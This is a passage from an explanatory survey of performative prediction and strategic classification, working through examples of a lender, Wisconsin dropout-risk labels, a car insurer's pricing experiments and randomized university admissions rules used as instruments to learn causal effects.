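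To see whether ordinary regression can make use of these conditions, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues took real features from US Census data on income and simulated outcomes in which predictions had an effect of known size. They trained a regression on records from one rule, with the prediction as an extra input, and tested it under a very different rule. When the first rule was linear and not random, the regression put all its weight on the prediction and did worse than a regression without it, despite having 200,000 records. (In the lender's case, this would mean concluding that y = 2ŷ and forecasting arrears of 2x under the new rule, which is wrong under both explanations.)

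They then changed the first rule by adding noise, including quadratic terms or rounding its predictions. In each case, the regression did as well as one trained on data from the new rule itself. But with only 5,000 records, the errors grew as the new rule differed more from the old one, and they recommend changing rules gradually. The simulated data were designed to meet the conditions, so the results do not show how often real records meet them. Like the model, the simulations also left out people who change their features in response to the rule and people whose outcomes depend on other people's predictions.

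### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

Wisconsin's public schools are a real example of a score with a threshold. From 2012 the state estimated each middle-school student's chance of graduating from high school on time, and labelled students as low, moderate or high risk. Schools were supposed to help the high-risk students first, and if that help worked, more of them would graduate on time than the state had estimated.

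*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) examined records of about 215,000 students. Of those labelled moderate risk, 83 per cent graduated on time, compared with fewer than 70 per cent of those labelled high risk. This gap shows that the labels sorted students well, but it doesn't show whether the labels helped them. The scores also understated students' chances of graduating, which could be because the warnings worked or because the model was badly calibrated.

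To measure the effect of the label, Perdomo and colleagues compared students just on either side of the line between moderate and high risk. The high-risk label appeared to raise the chance of graduating on time by about 5 percentage points, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −2 to 12, so the label may have had no effect. Using the threshold made it possible to identify the label's effect, but it meant discarding most of the data, because only 1,888 students were close enough to the line to be compared.

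The estimate also measures the combined effect of the label and whatever followed from it. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), nobody systematically recorded what schools did for students after seeing the scores. If the label helped, the records cannot show whether tutoring, counselling or something else was responsible.

### Variation that nobody planned

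When a decision maker deals with the same people repeatedly, outside events can partly substitute for randomization. *Causal Inference out of Control* (Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) considers a video site that bases each week's recommendations on what a user has just watched and on what it recommended the week before. To learn how recommendations affect viewing, an analyst again needs users with the same viewing but different recommendations.

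Suppose a jump in the price of Bitcoin leads some users of a video site to watch videos about cryptocurrency, and the site starts to recommend more of these videos to them. A week later, some other event changes what people watch. Two users may now be watching the same things but still get different recommendations, because the site partly repeats last week's choices. Cheng and colleagues prove that two such shocks in a row are enough to identify the effect of recommendations on what users watch, even if the site's rule involves no randomness. With records of only one step, a single shock is not enough in general.

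The proof assumes that viewing depends only on the previous week. If older habits matter too, the analyst has to compare users with the same longer history, and overlap becomes harder to find. Cheng and colleagues show this with US data on avocado prices and sales from 2015 to 2018, using price in place of the recommendation. When they compared periods with similar sales just before, both high and low prices occurred in every group. When they matched on nine earlier periods, about a quarter of the data had sales histories that were never followed by a high price. Assuming a short memory makes the effect identifiable, but the estimate may be wrong if older habits matter.

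Variation that comes from people's own choices is even riskier to rely on. In *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021) made four large comparisons on Twitter between randomized experiments and estimates based on users who chose the treatment themselves. In all but one, the estimate from users' choices had the opposite sign to the experimental one.

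### What retraining can uncover

Many decision makers refit their rules regularly to keep up with new data. Each refit changes people's incentives, and their responses can make features that used to move together vary separately. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues, 2021) studies when this happens. In this setting, as in hiring, the rule affects outcomes through the features.

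In the model, agents arrive one after another and see the current weights. Each agent has a fixed budget and a per-unit cost for changing each feature, and spends the whole budget on the feature that raises the score most per unit of cost. The outcome is θ*·x plus noise, where x is the agent's features after the changes. After each batch of agents, the decision maker runs a least-squares regression on all the records so far and publishes the fitted weights as the new rule.

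Suppose a university records applicants' school grades, x₁, and how expensive a car their parents drive to its visit day, x₂. In past records x₂ always equals x₁, and success at university is y = x₁. A score that gives weight w to grades and 1 − w to cars therefore fits the records perfectly for every w. Suppose the university happens to put all the weight on cars, and families respond by renting more expensive ones, which raises x₂ by 1. An earlier applicant with x₁ = 3 had x₂ = 3 and y = 3, while a new applicant with the same grades has x₂ = 4 and still has y = 3. The only weights that fit both applicants are 1 for grades and 0 for cars. Once the university uses these weights, applicants work on their grades, which helps them at university.

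The university has to keep its old records for this to work. Among the new applicants alone, x₂ is always x₁ + 1, so a regression that can adjust its intercept still couldn't determine separate coefficients for x₁ and x₂.

Retraining can also settle on the wrong weights. In another example from Bechavod and colleagues, two features have causal coefficients of 1 and 2. All agents start with both features at 0 and can raise either one by 1. If the first rule gives more weight to the first feature, everyone raises that one, and every outcome is 1. The records then show that the first feature's coefficient is 1, but any weight on the second feature fits them equally well. A common way to break such ties is to choose the smallest weights that fit, here 1 and 0. Agents then keep raising the first feature and every prediction is correct, so nobody finds out that the second feature has twice the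 effect.

Bechavod and colleagues therefore break ties the other way when several sets of weights fit equally well. Their procedure adds a large amount to the weights in a direction that the data don't determine. In the example, the second feature gets a weight above 1, agents switch to it, and outcomes rise to 2. They prove that agents will have tried all d features after d batches, if the batches are large enough. With batches of the best size, the error in the estimate of θ* after T agents is at most a constant times d√(d log d / T). Quadrupling the number of agents halves this bound.

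Bechavod and colleagues prefer retraining to testing one feature at a time because a bank, for example, may not want to ignore most of what it knows about a customer just to learn something. But their tie-breaking rule has a similar drawback. It puts a large weight on a feature because there is no evidence about it, so a bank that followed the rule would be running an experiment.

The theorem also requires that people change their features rather than fake them. If students raise their grades by cheating, their outcomes stay the same, and the regression will understate the effect of real learning on outcomes. If one activity always raises two features together, the regression can't separate their effects.

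The strongest assumption is that there is no confounding, so the noise averages zero whatever an agent's features are. A regression on pooled records uses both people's changes in response to the rule and the differences between them beforehand. Both give θ* when there is no confounding, but confounding makes the earlier differences misleading and biases the regression, which is why refitting never corrected the slope at the first university. Harris and colleagues observe that Bechavod and colleagues can use ordinary regression only because their model has no confounders.

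If the noise is unrelated to the features, as assumed here, enough past records reveal θ* even if no one responds to the score, unless some features are exact combinations of others. Strategic responses are needed only for such features, like the grades and cars above. When features are merely similar, responses can speed up the learning.

### Rules that survive retraining

A rule that no longer changes when the decision maker refits it does not necessarily describe the true causal relationship. In the lender example, α = 0.75 and β = 0.5 also fit the original records. If these are the true values, and the lender refits its rule to the latest data each year, arrears under ŷ = 0.5x are x, so the next rule is ŷ = x. Arrears then rise to 1.25x, and the following rules have slopes of 1.25, 1.375 and so on, approaching 1.5. At 1.5 the rule stops changing, because arrears are 0.75x + 0.5 × 1.5x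 = 1.5x, exactly as predicted.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) survey the theory of such processes in *Performative Prediction*. Let D(θ) be the data that result when the decision maker uses rule θ. A rule θ is *performatively stable* if no other rule fits D(θ) better, so the decision maker finds no reason in those data to change it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable rules to echo chambers, in which people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs.

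Retraining does not always reach a stable rule. The survey presents a theorem from 2020 that guarantees convergence if changing the rule shifts the data little enough, relative to how sharply the error rises as the rule moves away from its best fit. Each refit then shrinks the distance to the stable rule by at least a fixed factor. For the lender, each refit multiplies the distance by β, so it halves every year. With α = 0.5 and β = 1, each refit would add 0.5 to the slope, so it would never settle.

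The lender's stable slope is 1.5, twice the direct effect of debt. It forecasts arrears correctly as long as the lender keeps using it. But if the lender wrote off one unit of a borrower's debt and left the interest rate alone, arrears would fall by only 0.75.

A stable rule can also be a poor predictor. In an extreme case, a borrower's chance of repaying equals the lender's prediction, because the prediction determines the terms of the loan. If the lender predicts 0.5 for everyone, half of them repay and no feature indicates which half, so refitting gives 0.5 again. The average squared error is 0.25. If the lender predicted 1 for everyone, all of them would repay and the error would be zero. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes equilibria like the one at 0.5, in which predictions match the frequencies of outcomes exactly but explain none of the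 variance.

A *performatively optimal* rule has the smallest error on the data it produces. Predicting 1 for everyone is optimal in this sense, but so is predicting 0 for everyone, in which case nobody repays. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish *learning*, which reduces error by finding patterns in the data as they are, from *steering*, which reduces it by changing what people do. A decision maker that cares only about accuracy has no reason to steer people towards repayment rather than default.

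The lender's records are most informative before its rule settles. Borrowers with debt x were predicted to have arrears of 0.5x in the first year and x in the second, and their actual arrears rose from x to 1.25x. If nothing else changed, then α + 0.5β = 1 and α + β = 1.25, so α = 0.75 and β = 0.5. Once the rule has settled, borrowers with the same debt get the same prediction every year, so the later records cannot separate α from β on their own. The lender must also have kept its old predictions alongside the features and outcomes. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues report that the field's standard datasets rarely include such predictions.

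## A car insurer that tries out different pricing rules

The lender's records were informative because its rule happened to change. A decision maker can also change its rule on purpose to see how people respond. Shavit and colleagues consider a car insurer that publishes one pricing rule after another, lets new customers respond to each, and records their accidents. The insurer sees only some of a customer's features, and the customer's actions can also change the hidden ones.

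The insurer may have any of three aims. The first is *outcome maximization*, finding the rule that gives the best average outcome once customers respond to it, here the fewest accidents, even if its scores are poor forecasts. The second is low *prediction risk*, the average squared gap between score and outcome after customers have responded. An insurer that underestimates claims loses money, and one that overestimates them loses customers to competitors. The third is to estimate accurate causal coefficients for the features it sees, because they stay valid when the mix of customers changes.

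### A car, a minivan and a motorcycle licence

Shavit and colleagues show with an invented example that these aims can conflict. The insurer sees whether a customer owns a car, drives a minivan and has a motorcycle licence. It does not see how defensively the customer drives. With the features in that order, and with the outcome measured as safety (the reduction in expected accident costs), the causal coefficients are

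θ* = (0, 0, 1, 1)

Only the licence and defensive driving make a customer safer. Minivan drivers tend to drive defensively, perhaps because many of them are parents, so the minivan predicts safety without affecting it.

Customers can take two actions, which are the columns of M:

M₁ = (1, 0, 0, 2) and M₂ = (0, 0, 1, −2)

The first action is buying a new car, which makes people drive more defensively to protect it. The second is learning to ride a motorcycle. Learners get a licence and better understand how motorcyclists behave, but they also acquire a taste for thrills and drive less defensively. A unit of car-buying raises safety by 2, entirely through the hidden feature, defensive driving. A unit of learning to ride lowers safety by 1, because the licence adds 1 and less defensive driving subtracts 2.

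### The rule that makes customers safest

Let V be the matrix that keeps the visible features and sets the hidden ones to zero. Customers gain only from changes the insurer can see, so their best response is a = MᵀVθ. Their features move by MMᵀVθ, and the outcome changes by

θ*·MMᵀVθ = (VMMᵀθ*)·θ

Doubling all the weights doubles this change, so there is no best rule unless something limits the weights. Shavit and colleagues limit the length of θ to at most 1. The change is then largest when θ points in the same direction as VMMᵀθ*.

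In the example, the effects of the actions on safety are Mᵀθ* = (2, −1). Multiplying by M gives (2, 0, −1, 6), and V removes the last entry. The best rule is therefore (2, 0, −1)/√5, which raises safety by √5, or about 2.24. A rule that rewards only the licence lowers safety by 1.

So the best rule penalizes the licence, although the licence's own coefficient is +1, and rewards car ownership, whose coefficient is 0. To earn a reward for the licence, customers have to learn to ride, which also changes their driving. To set good incentives, the insurer needs to know the total effect of the action that a rule induces, not just the coefficient of the feature it rewards. An insurer that knew θ* exactly but nothing about M might well reward the licence and get more accidents.

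The penalty works because the model allows negative amounts of an action. Under the best rule, customers do −0.45 units of learning to ride and become more defensive drivers as a result. Kleinberg and Raghavan don't allow negative effort. With that restriction, the penalty has no effect, and the same rule raises safety by only 1.79, less than the 2 gained by putting all the weight on car ownership. The limit on the length of θ is also somewhat arbitrary, since measuring a feature in different units would change which rule is best.

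### Learning from average outcomes

The insurer knows neither θ* nor M, but it can find the best rule without them. It first publishes a rule with all weights at zero, so everyone pays the same and has no reason to change anything. It then publishes one rule for each visible feature, with a weight of 1 on that feature and 0 on the others. Compared with the zero rule, average safety is 2 higher under the car rule, the same under the minivan rule and 1 lower under the licence rule. These differences, (2, 0, −1), are the entries of VMMᵀθ*. The insurer scales this vector to length 1 and publishes it as the final rule.

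With d visible features, this takes d + 1 rounds, or four here. The insurer does not need to know which actions customers took or how many hidden features there are, because the accident figures reflect all the effects of those actions. If only some customers respond, every difference in the accident figures shrinks in the same proportion and the direction stays the same. Even if customers differ in what their actions achieve, these differences in accident figures lead to the rule that is best on average, as long as each customer responds in proportion to the weights.

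The method avoids the obstacle in the hiring case because the insurer intervenes instead of relying on past records. But the insurer learns only that rewarding car ownership prevents accidents, not that more careful driving is the reason.

No rule in the sequence depends on the results of an earlier one, so the insurer can try them all at once on separate groups of customers. If it assigns customers to the groups at random, a harsh winter affects all the groups equally. It can also start from its current rule instead of the zero rule and change one weight at a time. Small changes disturb customers less, but their effects are harder to measure. Changing a weight by 0.1 instead of 1 makes the effect ten times smaller, and measuring it with the same relative precision takes a hundred times as many customers.

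Accidents are rare, so the groups of customers have to be large. Suppose 5 per cent of customers make a claim each year and a new rule would reduce this to 4.5 per cent. The insurer needs about 28,000 customers under each rule to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. With ten features and eleven rules, it needs more than 300,000 customers in total.

### Predicting accidents after people respond

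For the second aim, Shavit and colleagues split the prediction risk into two parts. With b for the features before anyone responds, it is

E[((Vθ − θ*)·b)²] + E[((Vθ − θ*)·Ma)²] + a constant

The first part is the error the rule would make if nobody responded. It is small when the rule rewards whatever was correlated with safety in the past, including driving a minivan. The second part is the error in predicting how much the responses change the outcome, and it is small when the score and the outcome change by the same amount.

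Suppose the baseline features all have mean 0 and variance 1, and the only correlation is 0.5, between minivans and defensive driving. If nobody responded, the most accurate weights would be (0, 0.5, 1), with an average squared error of 0.75. But when everyone responds, these weights lead people to learn to ride. Their scores rise by 1 while their safety falls by 1, and this gap of 2 adds 4 to the error. The table compares this rule with the ones that serve each aim, leaving out random noise.

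| Rule | Weights (car, minivan, licence) | Change in safety | Prediction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest accidents | 0.89, 0, −0.45 | +2.24 | 5.42 |
| Lowest prediction risk | 0.32, 0.50, 0.52 | +0.13 | 1.15 |
| True causal coefficients | 0, 0, 1 | −1 | 5.00 |
| Best fit before responses | 0, 0.50, 1 | −1 | 4.75 |

The rule with the lowest prediction risk is hard to find in general because the risk is not *convex*. A convex function is shaped like a bowl, so going downhill always leads to the lowest point. Customers' effort is proportional to the weights, and the score multiplies the results of that effort by the weights again. The change in the score therefore grows with the square of the weights, while the change in the outcome is only proportional to them. The risk squares the gap between score and outcome, which makes it a polynomial of degree four in the weights.

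A rule that puts weight w only on car ownership raises the score by w² and safety by 2w. These increases are equal at w = 0 and w = 2 but differ by 1 at w = 1, so the second part of the risk has two low points with a hump between them. The first part does not always remove the hump. If car ownership varied little among customers, with a variance of 0.1, an insurer that started at w = 2 and improved its rule in small steps would stop at about 1.95, even though a weight of 0 predicts better.

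Shavit and colleagues show that the problem can still be solved if the rule that works best before people respond overestimates the effect of their responses on the outcome. A rule predicts this effect correctly if its weights lie on a certain ellipse (or its equivalent in more dimensions), overestimates it if they lie outside, and underestimates it if they lie inside. The risk is convex outside the ellipse but may not be inside.

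If the best rule before responses lies outside the ellipse, the rule with the lowest risk cannot lie inside it. A straight line from the best rule before responses to any rule inside crosses the ellipse. At the crossing, the second part of the risk is zero, and the first part is smaller than at the rule inside, because the crossing is closer to where that part is lowest. The crossing therefore has a lower risk than the rule inside. So the insurer loses nothing by treating the second part as zero inside the ellipse, and this makes the whole function convex. The condition holds in the example, since the weights (0, 0.5, 1) predict a gain of 1 where safety falls by 1.

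This search requires the insurer to publish a new rule at every step. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) propose a method that needs fewer samples when the data shift in proportion to the rule's weights. The decision maker publishes some random rules and the zero rule, estimates the shift, and then uses that estimate to search for the best rule on a computer. In their credit scoring simulation, a few thousand samples were enough, while a step-by-step search without a model of the shift had not fully converged after a million.

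The insurer's data also shift in proportion to the weights, so it needs no more rounds than the four it ran for the first aim. Those rounds show that the car rule raises car ownership by 1 and safety by 2, while the licence rule raises licences by 1 and lowers safety by 1. From these shifts and the records from the zero rule, the insurer can calculate the prediction risk of any other rule without publishing it.

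The split into two parts also requires that the product of each baseline feature and each change caused by responses average zero. When everyone makes the same change, this holds if features are measured from their averages and the rule has no adjustable intercept. But an insurer can easily adjust its intercept. If it kept the weights (0, 0.5, 1) and subtracted 2 from every score, the error would fall from 4.75 back to 0.75. Its predictions would then be as accurate as if nobody had responded, even though every customer had become less safe. If only half of the customers responded, no single intercept would correct the scores of both halves, and the lowest error with these weights would be 1.75.

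### When the coefficients can be recovered

When the insurer cannot observe defensive driving, it cannot learn θ* from the experiments. It finds that safety rises by 2 for each unit of car ownership that the rule brings about, and falls by 1 for each unit of licence. It would find the same averages if driving style did not matter, owning a car itself added 2 and having a licence itself subtracted 1. Varying the rule is not a valid instrument here, because the rule also affects safety through a habit that the insurer does not record. The insurer cannot learn the minivan's coefficient either, because no action changes minivan driving and the only evidence is the past correlation.

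If every cause is visible, only random noise is left unexplained, and an ordinary regression gives θ*. Experiments are still useful when some features hardly vary independently. Shavit and colleagues' procedure first measures how features vary without a rule, then rewards each feature in turn and measures which features change. It uses these measurements to find the rule that would produce the most informative data, and runs a regression on data collected under that rule. The procedure requires that natural variation and people's actions together move the features in every direction. As with the grades and cars at the university that retrained its rule, a shift that is the same for everyone adds no information to a regression with an intercept, so it is safer to pool the records from several rules.

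When everything is visible, the rule θ = θ* predicts as well as possible and its coefficients are correct by definition, but it does not prevent the most accidents, although Shavit and colleagues write that it achieves all three aims. By their formula, the rule that prevents the most accidents points in the direction MMᵀθ* = (2, 0, −1, 6). At length 1, that rule raises safety by about 6.4, while θ* scaled to the same length raises it by 3.5. Their claim becomes true if the insurer counts safety minus the cost of customers' efforts, because a customer scored by θ* chooses the action that maximizes this difference.

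In the example, the largest possible gain in safety would nearly triple, from 2.24 to 6.4, if the insurer could observe defensive driving. Many insurers now observe some of it through phone apps or devices in the car. *Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021) studies a monitoring programme at a large US insurer. The data covered more than a million customers, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Voluntary Self-Monitoring in the Auto Insurance Market*. Drivers who opted in became 30 per cent safer while monitored. Safer drivers were also more likely to opt in, so a simple comparison of monitored and unmonitored customers would have exaggerated the effect of monitoring, as a similar comparison might for the driving course.

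### Responses that are not proportional

The method for the first aim tests one feature at a time and adds up the results. This works because, with squared costs, effort is proportional to the weights. Effort is still proportional when some actions are harder than others or when one action makes another easier, both of which *Strategic Feature Selection* (2026) allows, so the method works there too. With other kinds of cost, it can fail completely.

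Kleinberg and Raghavan give each agent a fixed budget of effort, and their classroom example shows how the method can fail. Studying raises a student's marks on both the test and the homework, but cheating raises the test mark faster, and copying raises the homework mark faster. A teacher who tried the method would first put all the weight on the test, and students would cheat. The teacher would then put all the weight on the homework, and students would copy. Students would learn nothing in either round, so the teacher would conclude that no weights help, even though students would study if the weights were equal. A decision maker that suspects this kind of behaviour should also test combinations of features, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of features.

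A trial with real customers gives some idea of how drivers respond. In *Feedback and Financial Incentives for Reducing Cell Phone Use While Driving* (2024), Delgado, Ebert and colleagues randomly assigned 2,109 customers of the US insurer Progressive to a control group or one of five schemes for seven weeks, and 2,020 finished. An app measured how long they held their phones while driving. One scheme combined weekly feedback with payments of up to $50 in total, presented as money the driver would lose by using the phone too much. It cut phone use by 56 seconds per hour of driving, or 21 per cent, compared with the control group.

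Another scheme differed only in paying twice as much. In the linear model, this should have doubled the reduction in phone use to 112 seconds, but the measured reduction was 42 seconds (95 per cent confidence interval 13 to 72). The trial is an imperfect test of the model because it paid drivers for doing better than most similar drivers, with the full amount only for the best tenth, rather than for each second of phone use they avoided. Real discounts often have similar thresholds, though, and a driver who is far from the next one has little reason to respond to a larger prize.

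How the insurer paid may also matter. A payment of up to $50 at the end of the seven weeks, without feedback, had no statistically significant effect. So the weights of a rule may not be enough to predict how customers respond, and an insurer should test a rule in the form customers will experience.

Drivers' responses also depended on their earlier phone use. Under the scheme that paid drivers weekly, up to $50 in total, those in the second-highest quarter of earlier use cut their phone use by 157 seconds per hour, while the trial found no reduction among the heaviest users. These subgroup results are exploratory, but they conflict with a model in which effort does not depend on a person's baseline. Podimata (2025), in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*, notes that most work in the field gives all agents the same costs, which is often unrealistic.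 *Off-Policy Evaluation with Strategic Agents via Local Disclosure* (2026) gives each agent a personal sensitivity to cost. Such differences matter less for outcome maximization, which uses only averages, than for prediction, where a common intercept cannot correct for them.

### Waiting for accidents

The insurer has to wait for the outcomes under each rule. Shavit and colleagues recommend their methods for outcomes that arrive quickly, such as short-term creditworthiness, and not for long-term professional success. Accidents fall somewhere in between. With ten features, the insurer would need eleven rules, and trying them one after another, with a year's wait for claims each time, would take eleven years.

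An insurer could save time by measuring driving instead of accidents, but a driving measure may be only a proxy. Delgado and colleagues had no access to claims, so they could not tell whether less phone use led to fewer crashes. None of their schemes reduced hard braking. The planned *FEEDBACK trial* is meant to assess whether feedback and payments reduce the likelihood of crashes.

The effect may also fade. Delgado and colleagues no longer found a significant reduction in any group after the payments and feedback stopped, over a follow-up that averaged 40 days. If a discount works only while it lasts, the insurer has to keep paying for it. Other responses last longer than the rule that caused them. Someone who buys a car during one round still owns it in the next, so trying successive rules on the same customers would mix up the rules' effects. Shavit and colleagues assume new agents in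 every round and say that people who stay may require different techniques. An insurer that gives each customer only one rule avoids this problem.

### Experimenting on customers

In the example, the insurer learns that rewarding the licence is harmful by rewarding it and counting the additional accidents. Some of those accidents would injure people who are not its customers and never agreed to take part. The experiment can also be unfair to customers, because someone who bought a car to get a discount loses the discount if the insurer drops the rule after the trial.

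The insurer is also worse off, because it has to set aside what it already knows about risk. Under the zero rule, careful and reckless drivers pay the same, so careful drivers may leave for a competitor that charges them less. Their leaving would distort the results, because average accidents would rise without anyone driving differently. To guard against this, the insurer can assign rules at random among existing customers and keep counting the accidents of those who leave, if it can find out about those accidents.

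Shavit and colleagues accept that their methods make predictions much worse while the insurer is learning, and leave reducing these losses to later work. In *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*, Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022) address this problem for prediction. They try to keep *regret* low, meaning the total extra loss from using worse rules during the search. Each published rule yields full records of how people's data changed, not just a measure of how well the rule did. Their algorithm uses these records to bound the losses of untried rules.

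Insurance law may be a further obstacle. Almost all US states require that rates not be "unfairly discriminatory". The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the body of US state insurance regulators, recommends in its *Price Optimization White Paper* (2015) that two customers with the same risk profile pay the same premium for the same coverage. Randomly assigned pricing rules would often break this principle. The white paper is about insurers that charge more to customers who are unlikely to shop around, and it does not ban experiments, but a regulator could reasonably apply the same reasoning to experiments. The Progressive trial kept its payments separate from the premium, and at the time phone use did not count towards participants' insurance rating. An insurer could test other incentives in the same way, but it would be studying only volunteers, and only about one in eight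 of the customers Progressive invited agreed to take part.

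## University admissions: changes in the rule as an instrument

The car insurer could not learn the causal coefficients from its experiments because its pricing rules also changed how defensively people drove. A university may be better able to learn them, because much of what it doesn't record about applicants is their background, such as the family they grew up in, which they can't change to get a higher score. Harris and colleagues' method relies on this difference.

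Background still biases ordinary regression, as home support did in the opening section. Applicants from better-off families tend to have both higher scores on the SAT, a standardized test used in US admissions, and higher college grades. Collecting more records does not remove this bias.

### What makes a rule an instrument

Harris and colleagues illustrate confounding with ice cream. People who eat more of it get sunburned more often, because both happen in sunny weather. Suppose a shop sent a voucher for free ice cream to a randomly chosen half of the town. If the people with vouchers ate more ice cream but did not get sunburned more often, ice cream would not be the cause. The voucher is an instrument, and using it does not require data on the weather.

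A published admissions rule can serve as an instrument, like the voucher, if it changes applicants' features, affects college grades only through those features, and is independent of applicants' backgrounds. Harris and colleagues say the first two conditions hold "by design", but this refers to the design of their model, so a real university would have to check them.

The first condition holds if applicants know the rule and have time to act on it. The university can check in its own records whether features change with the rule. The second holds in the model because the unrecorded causes, o, are fixed. In practice it could fail if the university gave scholarships to applicants with high scores. A more generous rule would then give students more money, and those who no longer needed a part-time job might get better grades. The rule would then affect grades other than through school records.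 Records of rules, features and grades generally cannot rule this out, so the university has to argue from what it knows about its students.

The university can meet the third condition by choosing rules at random. In the model, applicants arrive one at a time, as in rolling admissions, where universities decide on applications as they come in. Each applicant faces a new rule.

### Two regressions and a division

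Take the university from the opening section where test scores have no effect on college grades and ordinary regression gives a slope of 0.5. It now tosses a coin for each applicant and publishes a weight of either 0 or 1 on the test score. Applicants under rule 1 raise their test scores by 1, and applicants under rule 0 do nothing. Harris and colleagues estimate the causal coefficient by *two-stage least squares*, which here takes three steps:

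1. Regress the feature on the rule. Test scores are on average 1 point higher under rule 1, so the slope is 1.
2. Regress the outcome on the rule. College grades are on average the same under both rules, so the slope is 0.
3. Divide the second slope by the first. The estimate is 0/1 = 0, which is correct.

At the other university, where test scores do raise grades, the second slope and the estimate are both 0.5. We could not distinguish these two universities from any number of past records, but we can by tossing a coin for each applicant.

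The method works because the coin gives both groups the same average home support, which cancels when the university compares them. An ordinary regression on the same records does not use the coin. At the first university it gives a slope of 0.44 instead of 0.5, because the coin adds some variation in test scores that is unrelated to home support, but most of the variation is still confounded by home support.

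With several features, the division becomes a set of equations. The first regression estimates Ω, the average of MMᵀ over applicants, which gives the change in each feature per unit of weight on each feature. The second estimates λ = Ωθ*, the change in the outcome per unit of weight. The causal coefficients are then

θ* = Ω⁻¹λ

Suppose a university records test scores and school grades, and that only school grades affect college grades, with a coefficient of 0.5. Applicants can take test preparation, which adds 1 to the test score per unit of effort, or study, which adds 1 to both features. A weight of 1 on the test leads them to do one unit of each, so test scores rise by 2, school grades by 1 and college grades by 0.5. A weight of 1 on school grades leads them only to study, so both features rise by 1 and college grades again rise by 0.5. The university, which sees only these averages,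 has to solve

2θ₁ + θ₂ = 0.5

θ₁ + θ₂ = 0.5

Subtracting one equation from the other gives θ₁ = 0 for the test, and so θ₂ = 0.5 for school grades.

Rewarding the test raised college grades here, even though the test has no effect on them, because applicants put some of their effort into studying. A university that only wanted higher college grades could stop after the second regression and choose a rule in the direction of λ, like the insurer looking for the fewest accidents. Here that means equal weights on the test and school grades.

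The effort conversion matrix M can differ between applicants in ways related to their background without biasing the estimate. Well-off applicants may find it easier to raise their scores, for instance. Harris and colleagues warn that their model also assumes applicants know the rule fully, respond rationally and have quadratic costs of effort. They say these assumptions need testing before anyone relies on the results. For the causal coefficients, this warning seems stronger than necessary. If only half of the applicants respond, both slopes halve and their ratio stays the same. If applicants misread the rule, their features still change, and college grades change with them in the proportions given by θ*.

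A more serious assumption is that a feature has the same effect on everyone. Suppose half of the applicants respond to a rule by raising their school grades by 3 points, and each point raises their college grades by 0.2. The other half raise their school grades by 1 point, which raises their college grades by 0.6. School grades then rise by 2 on average and college grades by 0.6, so the estimated effect of a point is 0.3. This is lower than the average effect, 0.4, because the method gives more weight to applicants who respond more. A university that used the estimate to plan tutoring for everyone would underestimate the benefit.

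### How much the rule has to vary

Harris and colleagues prove a bound on the error when the university draws each weight independently at random. With m features, T applicants and a variance of σ² in each weight, the error is at most of the order of

√m / (σ²√T)

leaving out logarithms. Four times as many applicants halve the bound. The weights can vary around any average, so the university could make small random changes to a rule it considers reasonable.

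Small changes cost precision, however, as they did for the insurer. Some difference in average grades between the groups will always arise by chance, and dividing it by a small change in features magnifies it. At the first university, 1,600 applicants under rules 0 and 1 give an estimate with a standard error of 0.05. Under rules 0.4 and 0.6, test scores differ by only 0.2 between the groups, and the same precision takes 40,000 applicants. (An ordinary regression on the 1,600 applicants would have a standard error of about 0.01, but around the wrong value of 0.44.)

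The bound overstates how many applicants the university needs when the changes in the rule are small. Rules 0.4 and 0.6 have a fifth of the spread of rules 0 and 1, so the university needs 25 times as many applicants, but the bound gives 625 times as many. The bound is too high because its proof uses the largest possible weight where the spread of the weights would be enough.

Larger changes also have drawbacks. Under rule 1, a coin toss leads applicants to the first university to spend effort worth 0.5 each on a test score that does nothing for their education. Harris and colleagues acknowledge that random rules may seem unfair and suggest choosing a variance that is acceptable in the setting. The university would also have to choose between applicants who prepared for different rules. It could reserve a share of its places for each group, but someone who narrowly missed a place might still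 have won one under the other rule.

### A simulated admissions office

Harris and colleagues tested the method on artificial applicants that they generated to resemble the 1,000 students in SATGPA, a public dataset of SAT scores, school grades and college grades. They set the true effects themselves, so that an extra point in the school grade average added 0.5 to the college average and the SAT score added nothing.

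The applicants came from either advantaged or disadvantaged backgrounds. On average, the advantaged applicants started with SAT scores 200 points higher and school grades 0.4 points higher, and could raise both more easily. They also got one grade point more at college for reasons unrelated to their school records. In response to the rules, disadvantaged applicants raised their SAT scores by about 36 points on average and advantaged ones by about 91. Harris and colleagues compare these gains with the 46 points that real students gain on average between their first and second attempts.

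Each simulation ran for 5,000 rounds, with one applicant and one random rule per round, and the results are averages over 10 runs. According to ordinary regression, 100 more SAT points would raise the college average by about 0.05, and this error did not go away as the number of records grew. The instrument-based estimate approached the true effect, zero, and its error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds, as the theory predicts.

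The researchers set the SAT's effect to zero before they began, so the result is not a finding about the SAT. They cite research to support this choice but concede that it may be contentious. In a summary for general readers, Harris and colleagues write that they make no claims about how far colleges should use SAT scores or school grades. No real applicant responded to any of the rules. The researchers built all the method's conditions into the simulation, which confirms that the method finds the right answer when those conditions hold.

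The simulated rules also varied far more than a real university's could. The weight on the SAT averaged 1 but varied so widely that more than a third of the rules penalized applicants for a higher score. Harris and colleagues nonetheless describe the rules as slight perturbations of a reasonable rule. With changes small enough for a real university to accept, 5,000 applicants could easily be too few.

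### Equal merit, unequal scores

Harris and colleagues also argue that using θ* as the rule is fair to applicants. They use *individual fairness*, the principle that similar people should receive similar scores, so the result depends on how they define similarity. They measure how much two applicants differ in the baseline values of their causal features and in their ability to change those features through effort. The gap between the applicants' scores must not exceed the sum of these two differences. They prove that θ*, scaled to length 1, always meets this standard, and that other rules can violate it by an arbitrarily large amount.

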